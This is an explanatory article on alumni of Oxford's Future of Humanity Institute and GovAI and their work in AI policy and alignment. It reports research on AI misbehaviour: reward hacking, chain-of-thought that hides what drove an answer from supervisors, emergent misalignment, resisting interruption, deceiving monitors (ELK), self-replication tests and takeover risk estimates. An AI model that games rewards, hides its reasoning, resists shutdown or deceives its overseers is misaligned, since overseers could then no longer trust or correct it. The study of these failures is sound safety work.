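# People from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI who went on to lead AI policy and safety

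## What were the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI, and who counts as an alumnus?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially the risk of extinction and the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as part of FHI, left Oxford in 2021 and is now an independent think tank. It studies the rules, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

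Neither group was large, but people who had worked or studied there went on to senior posts at the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in the British and American governments, and at think tanks and start-ups. Some work on policy and others on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. How much credit the institutes deserve for these careers depends partly on how they hired, how long people stayed and why they left.

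### From a three-year grant to forty staff

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom secured a small portion of it, enough to pay a few people for three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Between 2006 and 2012, the Oxford school named after Martin paid FHI the equivalent of less than 2 per cent of the gift. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, gives the total as £1.3 million.

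The early institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took whatever work paid. They spent the first years on an EU project about the ethics of improving human memory and thinking. Later the reinsurer Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers ran a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models.

AI became FHI's main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Sandberg dates the institute's turn to AI to a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. FHI then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Bostrom's book, published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, argued that machines far more capable than people could be very hard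 to control, and that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman praised it.

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, granted FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Sandberg writes that much of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to hire and later stopped hiring for FHI altogether. Many people at FHI also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior philosophers, had helped found the movement.

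In 2018 FHI gave younger people two new ways to join, a two-year Research Scholars Programme led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and scholarships for doctoral students at Oxford. Sandberg says FHI peaked just before the pandemic at around 40 staff, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. Bostrom gives "about fifty" on his website. The two may be counting different people.

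FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30 per cent of them were offered the chance to stay on, so most would build their careers elsewhere.

### GovAI's three starting dates

GovAI says it was founded at Yale University in 2016, with the political scientist Allan Dafoe as founding director, and became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018. Sandberg dates it to 2017, when Dafoe joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program. The dates are compatible if 2016 marks the start of Dafoe's group at Yale, 2017 the move to FHI, and 2018 the point when the programme became a centre. Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, also from 2018, set out the questions that the new field should study.

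The programme grew into FHI's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021, and Ben Garfinkel, who had been in the group since its first year at FHI, took over as director. Sandberg says it left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Dafoe later went to Google DeepMind. GovAI seems to have become fully independent legally only after it left Oxford. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its "first full year as an independent organization", and its first audit covered the accounts for 2024.

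### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the philosophy faculty barred FHI from fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

People from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) say bureaucracy slowly strangled it. The farewell notice on its website cites "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg says a small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough reports that Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's forecasting of Covid-19, was offered philanthropic money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The plan fell through because the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, not least because it would have paid outside software engineers. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty meant the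 freezes to stifle the institute. Bostrom called what happened "death by bureaucracy" in a statement reprinted in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. He added that most of his researchers by then were not philosophers.

Oxford has said very little about the closure. In a three-sentence statement, it said that it regularly reviews how it organises research, that it decided to close FHI after such a review, and that it recognises the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Most of what the public knows about the faculty's side of the quarrel therefore comes from former members of FHI.

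Several of them criticise their old employer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who later helped start a sister centre at Cambridge, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough lists are minor: staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and left the faculty paying the monthly bill for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Cotton-Barratt made more serious criticisms in his August 2021 resignation letter, which later reached the faculty against his wishes. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Even Sandberg, who writes as a loyal insider, concedes that FHI "did not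 invest enough in university politics".

These admissions deserve weight because they go against the loyalties of the people who made them. Ough also points out that the Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests but more conventional academic habits, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Most likely, both sides contributed to the quarrel, but only the faculty had the power to stop hiring. By June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Some researchers left because FHI could no longer keep or replace anyone, rather than because it had placed them in jobs elsewhere.

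FHI's last years overlapped with a scandal over an email Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while discussing how others would take the remark. In January 2023, after learning that the critic Émile P. Torres had found the email, he published it himself with an apology in which he called it "disgusting". Some FHI staff thought the apology was badly judged. The university suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and considered the apology sincere, and he returned to work. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had played any part in FHI's closure and the university said no.

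### GovAI in 2026

GovAI has outgrown FHI, its parent organization. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, including visiting posts, and in late November 2026 its *Team* page listed about 60 staff and visiting researchers, plus outside affiliates. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double what it spent in 2024. Coefficient Giving helps fund GovAI, as it did FHI. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and now has a second office in Washington.

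Much of the research turns broad worries into estimates that a company or ministry could use. In a 2025 report, the GovAI researcher Luca Righetti modelled what would happen if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. In the model, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of graduates who could do this would increase the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. Eleven outside reviewers reached similar central estimates, all with wide uncertainty.

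Garfinkel, now executive director, holds an Oxford doctorate in international relations. In the annual report, he argues that AI has already begun to transform the world and that governments in particular lack information about it and staff who understand it. GovAI's research and training address those two shortages.

The annual report from early 2026 lists Markus Anderljung, for years the best-known person at GovAI after its directors, as Director of Policy and Research. By November he was Principal Researcher, and John Halstead was Director of Research. Anderljung works on regulating the most capable AI models and on using computing power as a policy tool. He was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, working on the part about models that pose systemic risk. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI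 Act. He was earlier seconded to the British Cabinet Office.

The training side is now the larger source of alumni. In GovAI's main programme, fellows spend three months on a supervised research project and attend seminars. Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report gives a record 74 fellows for 2025, while the chapter on training gives 81. The higher figure fits better with GovAI's forecast of about 100 fellows in 2026, which it describes as a rise of nearly 25 per cent. On either count, GovAI had more fellows in 2025 than FHI had staff at its peak.

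### Bostrom since the closure

Bostrom's professorship ended in 2024 along with the institute. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he now works from the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded and where he is principal researcher. Macrostrategy is his term for the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term future. His book *Deep Utopia* came out on 27 March 2024, less than three weeks before FHI closed. In it, he considers what people would live for if superintelligence had arrived safely and solved their practical problems. Bostrom told Ough that his thinking had undergone "no fundamental shift", though some took the book as a sign of new optimism.

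His recent papers deal with who should build very advanced AI, and when. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, takes up the first of these. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most mental work. Some want a state crash programme on the model of the Manhattan Project, others a new international body. Bostrom would leave the work to one or more corporations, under these conditions:

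- investors from many countries can buy shares;
- owners have protection against expropriation;
- the companies accept stricter corporate governance;
- a government sets the framework for responsible development, possibly as a partner;
- states add whatever international agreements prove desirable and feasible.

Bostrom claims that this arrangement would include more of the world, suit the incentives of those involved and be easier to bring about than the alternatives. He also calls it "basically the status quo", or more precisely a model that the status quo imperfectly approximates, and says he does not have very high conviction in it. Much would depend on the government's framework, which contains the safety rules.

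*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) is more provocative. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, with ordinary ageing and death as the disease. Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" stance, which here means he counts only what happens to people already alive. The simplest version of his argument compares life expectancies. Suppose people can expect *L*₀ more years without superintelligence, *L*₁ more years if it arrives safely, and none if it goes wrong. Launching it then raises their expected remaining years whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁. This threshold is very high if safe superintelligence would lengthen lives enormously, and it reaches 97 per cent on one set of the paper's assumptions.

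Bostrom does not call a risk of that size acceptable. His fuller models allow for safety improving over time, for extra years being worth less to people who already have many, and for giving priority to the worst off. In many of them, the best strategy is still to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the version for online discussion, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the analysis leaves out important factors, including the effect on extinction risk from an impersonal perspective. This is a large omission because future generations were central to FHI's own case for caution. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's website still carries Häggström's praise for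 *Superintelligence* as perhaps the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*.

### Kinds of tie

"Alumnus" here means anyone who held a staff post, studentship, fellowship or formal affiliation at FHI or GovAI, so some alumni had much closer ties than others.

| Tie | What it involved | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A salaried research or operations post | Two or three years at FHI, sometimes longer; open-ended for GovAI's permanent staff |
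| Doctoral scholar | FHI funding for a student taking an Oxford doctorate, in any subject from law to zoology | The doctorate |
| Research scholar | Time to develop one's own research among senior colleagues | Two years at FHI, one year at GovAI |
| Fellow on GovAI's seasonal programme | One supervised project, with seminars | Three months |
| Research associate or affiliate | A formal link, usually alongside a job elsewhere | No fixed term |

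Titles can mislead because "fellow" may mean an employee or a trainee. A "senior research fellow" at FHI was an employee, as a "research fellow" at GovAI is now, while a "seasonal fellow" is a trainee who stays for three months. "Affiliate" is an even looser term. GovAI's list of affiliates includes its founder, Dafoe, and Hiski Haukkala, who directs the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. Running GovAI was plainly part of Dafoe's career, but Haukkala's presence on the list isn't evidence that GovAI helped him become a director. An affiliation like his may add more to GovAI's standing than to the affiliate's.

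The length of a person's stay matters because an institute needs time to change what someone knows or wants to work on. Three months can lead to a first publication and some introductions. Doctoral scholars stayed for years, but their supervisors and departments also deserve some credit. Timing matters too, because an affiliation that began after someone was already prominent cannot explain how they became prominent.

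Many well-known people took part in FHI events or projects without becoming alumni in any of these senses. Hassabis spoke at the 2011 conference, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an FHI workshop.

The date of an affiliation also determines which institute it counts toward. Anyone on Dafoe's team at Oxford before GovAI left in 2021 was at both FHI and GovAI, so adding the two institutes' lists together counts those people twice. Someone who joined GovAI later has no link to FHI through that post, and a fellow who spent the summer of 2025 in its London office may never have been to Oxford.

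## Which alumni went to AI companies and alignment research?

Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI. Three more of the centre's affiliates, Joslyn Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask, also work there.

### Dafoe, Shevlane and capability thresholds

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda divided AI governance into three areas: what AI may become able to do and how soon, how companies and states compete or cooperate over it, and what institutions people would choose if they could agree. Much of the agenda concerns races to develop AI, in which a developer that fears losing has a reason to skimp on safety even if every competitor would prefer to go slower.

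Dafoe still considers competition central. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2025, he argued that societies find it very hard to refuse powerful technologies because they would lose ground to societies that adopt them. He thinks people can influence how AI develops, but only by working with these competitive pressures.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Staff work out how AI could contribute to severe harm in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, then define a "critical capability level" at which a model without extra safeguards would pose a serious risk. In the 2025 version, a model reaches one of the cyber levels if it can cut the cost of high-impact attacks to about a tenth.

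The company tests its models at intervals and sets an alert threshold below the critical level, to leave time to respond. A model that reaches the alert threshold triggers a response plan, which can include tighter security to prevent theft of the model and limits on what users can do with it. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

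Dafoe announced the framework with his colleagues Anca Dragan and Helen King. The joint byline makes him one of its public sponsors, but it does not show which parts he designed.

The idea of testing for dangerous capabilities has a clearer link to Oxford. Toby Shevlane worked in Dafoe's group while taking an Oxford doctorate, then joined DeepMind. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed testing whether a model could do great harm and whether it would tend to do so. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, weapons acquisition and self-replication. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how tightly to guard it. Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel, Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung, all from GovAI's early years, were co-authors. Leung worked at OpenAI before entering government.

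Shevlane's earlier work dealt with what a developer should do with a model after building it. Under "structured access", the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can then watch for misuse and withdraw access, which it can't do after publishing the model for anyone to download. But outside researchers lose some freedom to inspect the model.

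Shevlane later co-founded Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, and is its chief executive. In summer 2025 Mantic's system came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for predicting world events. The result was impressive for its time, though the scoring favours entrants who answer every question and keep updating their forecasts, which is easier for a machine than for people with limited time.

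The framework's main weakness is that Google DeepMind sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. As a further check, OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, and a former GovAI affiliate helped it do so.

### Toner and the vote to remove Altman

Helen Toner was only loosely connected to Oxford, as a GovAI research affiliate in 2018 while she studied China's AI industry from Beijing. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021 while working at CSET, a Washington think tank. She now sits on GovAI's board with Tasha McCauley, who also served with her on OpenAI's board.

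A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI's business. Its duty was to make AI benefit humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to remove Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

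Toner explained the vote on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She made these accusations:

- The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.
- Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund.
- He gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.
- After she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to push her out.

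Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chair, replied that he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI has not published the full review.

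These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Toner's main complaint was about Altman's honesty, and a board that cannot believe its chief executive has lost trust in him. They mainly disagree about whether his conduct justified firing him. Sutskever's 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports part of Toner's account. He had sent the independent directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". But many of his examples came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he had not checked all of them with the people involved.

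Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that governments must therefore regulate them.

### Leike and the promise of computing power

Jan Leike spent about six months at FHI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2016. He then joined DeepMind but stayed affiliated with FHI as a research associate. Ough notes that he later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training language models on people's judgements.

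Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train software agents on tasks whose goals are hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If *R*(A) is the total reward it assigns to clip A, it estimates the chance that the person prefers A to B as:

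exp *R*(A) / (exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B))

The agent then trains to earn more of the predicted reward while the person keeps comparing new clips. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work.

The method rewards whatever looks good to the judge. In one experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Much of Leike's later research is about this problem, which gets worse as AI takes on work that people cannot easily check.

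Jan Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever began leading a new team there, Superalignment, which aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had much more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and *Fortune* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never came close to receiving its promised 20 per cent. Because the promise covered four years and included no public schedule, outsiders could not have caught the shortfall early.

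Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar work. In 2025 he co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers put hints in test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases, so a supervisor relying on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in the rest.

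He has nevertheless become more hopeful, arguing in a January 2026 essay that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable. He still prefers to build AI that can take over alignment research, an approach that depends on people being able to trust the AI's work.

### Brundage and outside audits

Miles Brundage worked at FHI from 2016 to 2018 and at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. On his website, he lists three successive posts at OpenAI: research scientist on the policy team, head of policy research, and senior adviser on readiness for AGI. Cullen O'Keefe, another GovAI affiliate, also worked on policy at OpenAI.

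When he left in October 2024, he wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish, less bias from working for a company, and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. He added that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either.

In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. As Fortune (2026) summarised his case, companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". According to The Decoder, AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

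*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has 48 authors, four of whom were at GovAI. It proposes that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and best practice elsewhere.

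Their most distinctive proposal is to audit the whole company instead of one model. A company may control its flagship product well but give an internal model wider permissions and weaker safeguards. It may protect its public service but leave the model itself easy to steal, or it may change a filter a week after the audit. Auditors should therefore examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of computing use, for example, could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

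The authors propose four levels of assurance, with rough costs that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Problems auditors could catch | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | $1 million or more |
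| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for those closest to the cutting edge. They thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

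OpenAI provided a test case on 16 November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would examine its work from inside the company. Staff from three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, had helped write the AVERI paper. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

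In some respects the access is better than level 1 requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will take no payment and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The AVERI authors also want boards to see unredacted reports.

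But the assessments fall well short of an audit of the company. They deal mainly with unintended behaviour, one of AVERI's four kinds of risk. None of the announced projects covers addiction to AI or OpenAI's defences against theft of its models. Level 2 would also require interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

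OpenAI also keeps a good deal of control. Under the terms Transluce published, OpenAI approves the group's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although hidden internal models are one of AVERI's main reasons for auditing whole companies. Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, whereas AVERI wants independent mediation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought such control because they feared for their trade secrets.

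Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

The assessments probably amount to a thorough level 1 on AVERI's scale, with some of the access of level 2. They also fall short of Altman's pledge in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. AVERI had published a detailed proposal for a standard ten months earlier, though none has been agreed.

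Brundage's idea now has some official support. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could fulfil it by commissioning the kind of narrow review that AVERI warns against.

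### Evans, Armstrong and research outside the big companies

Owain Evans worked on alignment at FHI for several years and now leads Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. At Oxford he helped create TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods, such as myths about health. In the 2021 study, the best model answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned common misconceptions more thoroughly. That trend applies to the models of 2021, which had little training in how to answer questions.

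Evans's best-known later finding is "emergent misalignment", which a team he led published in 2025 (Betley et al.). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not mention them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, such as by praising the idea of AI enslaving humans and giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

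The team also trained a model on similar flawed code that users had requested for a computer security class. That model did not turn hostile, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to guess the outcome, and most did not expect it. Evans and his co-authors concluded that alignment research still lacks a theory that could predict such results.

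Stuart Armstrong was one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers. He and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), on how to stop a machine without teaching it to resist being stopped. Suppose a robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but people carry it back in whenever it rains. It may learn that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors even on dry days.

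Orseau and Armstrong showed that the risk depends on how the agent learns. One common method, Q-learning, values each action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, even if it doesn't. Interruptions therefore don't distort what the agent learns in the long run, provided it keeps exploring. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually follows, so it needs a small change to get the same protection. The proof covers only bias in learning, not an agent that understands what an off switch is and plans to disable it.

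Armstrong later left FHI and co-founded Aligned AI, an Oxford start-up, with Rebecca Gorman. In 2025 they and two colleagues published a filter that uses a language model to screen prompts for attempts to bypass another model's safeguards. It blocked 99.8 per cent of the prompts that had succeeded in their own replication of a known attack method. It is unclear how active the company is in late 2026.

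## Which alumni went to governments and policy institutes?

Jade Leung moved from GovAI to OpenAI and then into the British government, where she became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Others from the Oxford groups went to Washington, Cambridge or institutes that try to influence governments from outside.

### Leung and the AI Security Institute

Leung joined Dafoe's team at FHI in 2017, the team's first year, and earned a doctorate in AI governance at Oxford. GovAI's *Jade Leung* says she helped found and lead the centre, as head of research and partnerships. After working at an investment firm, she went to OpenAI, where she became governance lead in June 2022, according to BusinessCloud. Her team worked on safety standards, regulation and international cooperation.

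Leung joined the government in October 2023, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). A month later, ministers turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which they renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. As its chief technology officer, Leung ran the technical work.

AISI tests advanced models, often before release, for abilities that could threaten the public or national security. Staff may give a model questions about virology, or a practice computer network to break into. In other tests, experts try to get round a model's safeguards, or researchers compare how well novices do a task with and without the model's help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said its testers had broken the safeguards of every system they tried, though on some newer models this took hours instead of minutes.

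The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator and cannot force a company to hand over a model or fix a fault, so its access depends on companies' goodwill. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. That expertise gives companies a reason to cooperate, but *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

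In August 2025 Leung also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She reported directly to him and to the science secretary, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Her predecessor, Matt Clifford, called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser".

She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 23 September, cites "personal circumstances". She remains in government as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to its AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. GovAI's website still lists her old posts.

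In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps data centres get planning permission and power. The credit for AISI is the easiest to support, since she ran its technical side for almost three years. She inherited the Growth Zones policy, which came from a plan that Clifford wrote and the government adopted in January 2025, seven months before she became adviser.

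### Christiano and the American institute

At about the same time as Britain, the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Paul Christiano was the institute's first head of AI safety. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the announcement of his appointment to 16 April 2024, the day FHI closed.

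Christiano was a research associate of FHI, but he studied and worked in California. He was at OpenAI when he and Leike published their work on learning from human preferences in 2017. In 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

ARC's first major report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), describes a hypothetical AI system guarding a diamond in a vault, which people monitor through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the video would look fine. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to train it to tell people.

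The obvious method, asking the AI questions and rewarding correct answers whenever people know the truth, can't distinguish an AI that reports what it has worked out from one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera fools people, and in those cases nobody can mark them. ARC considered a series of possible fixes and found a way for each to fail.

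ARC also tested models for companies. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an ARC team checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found that it could not do so effectively. That team later became METR, one of the groups now assessing OpenAI from inside.

Paul Christiano's government job also centered on testing. He would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities "of national security concern", according to NIST's page *Paul Christiano (Fed)*.

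In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were considering resigning over Paul Christiano's appointment. According to TFTC's *‘AI Doomer’ Paul Christiano Appointed to Lead US AI Safety Efforts* (2024), they complained that his association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future should be a moral priority) could compromise the institute's objectivity. The evidence for a revolt is thin. Ars Technica, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, wrote only of "rumors".

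In both accounts, Christiano saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would end in "doom", but this confuses two estimates. In *My Views on "Doom"*, a post from April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, through a takeover or otherwise, within ten years of building powerful AI.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release, and that autumn the institute tested some of them jointly with AISI. The next administration kept the testing but dropped "safety" from the institute's name. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST's profile of Christiano still gives his title at the old institute, so it doesn't show whether he kept a post at the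 new one.

In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported that month in its article on the lectures, *'Sock puppets'*. He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, a worry close to the one about the diamond. It is hard to tell how far his view has moved since 2023, because "high" is not a number and the earlier 22 per cent had no deadline.

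### CSET and the chip controls

Several of GovAI's early members went to Washington well before Christiano's appointment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in early 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a founding grant of $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy was also funding most of FHI's growth at the time.

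| Early CSET staff | Tie to Oxford | Post at CSET | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
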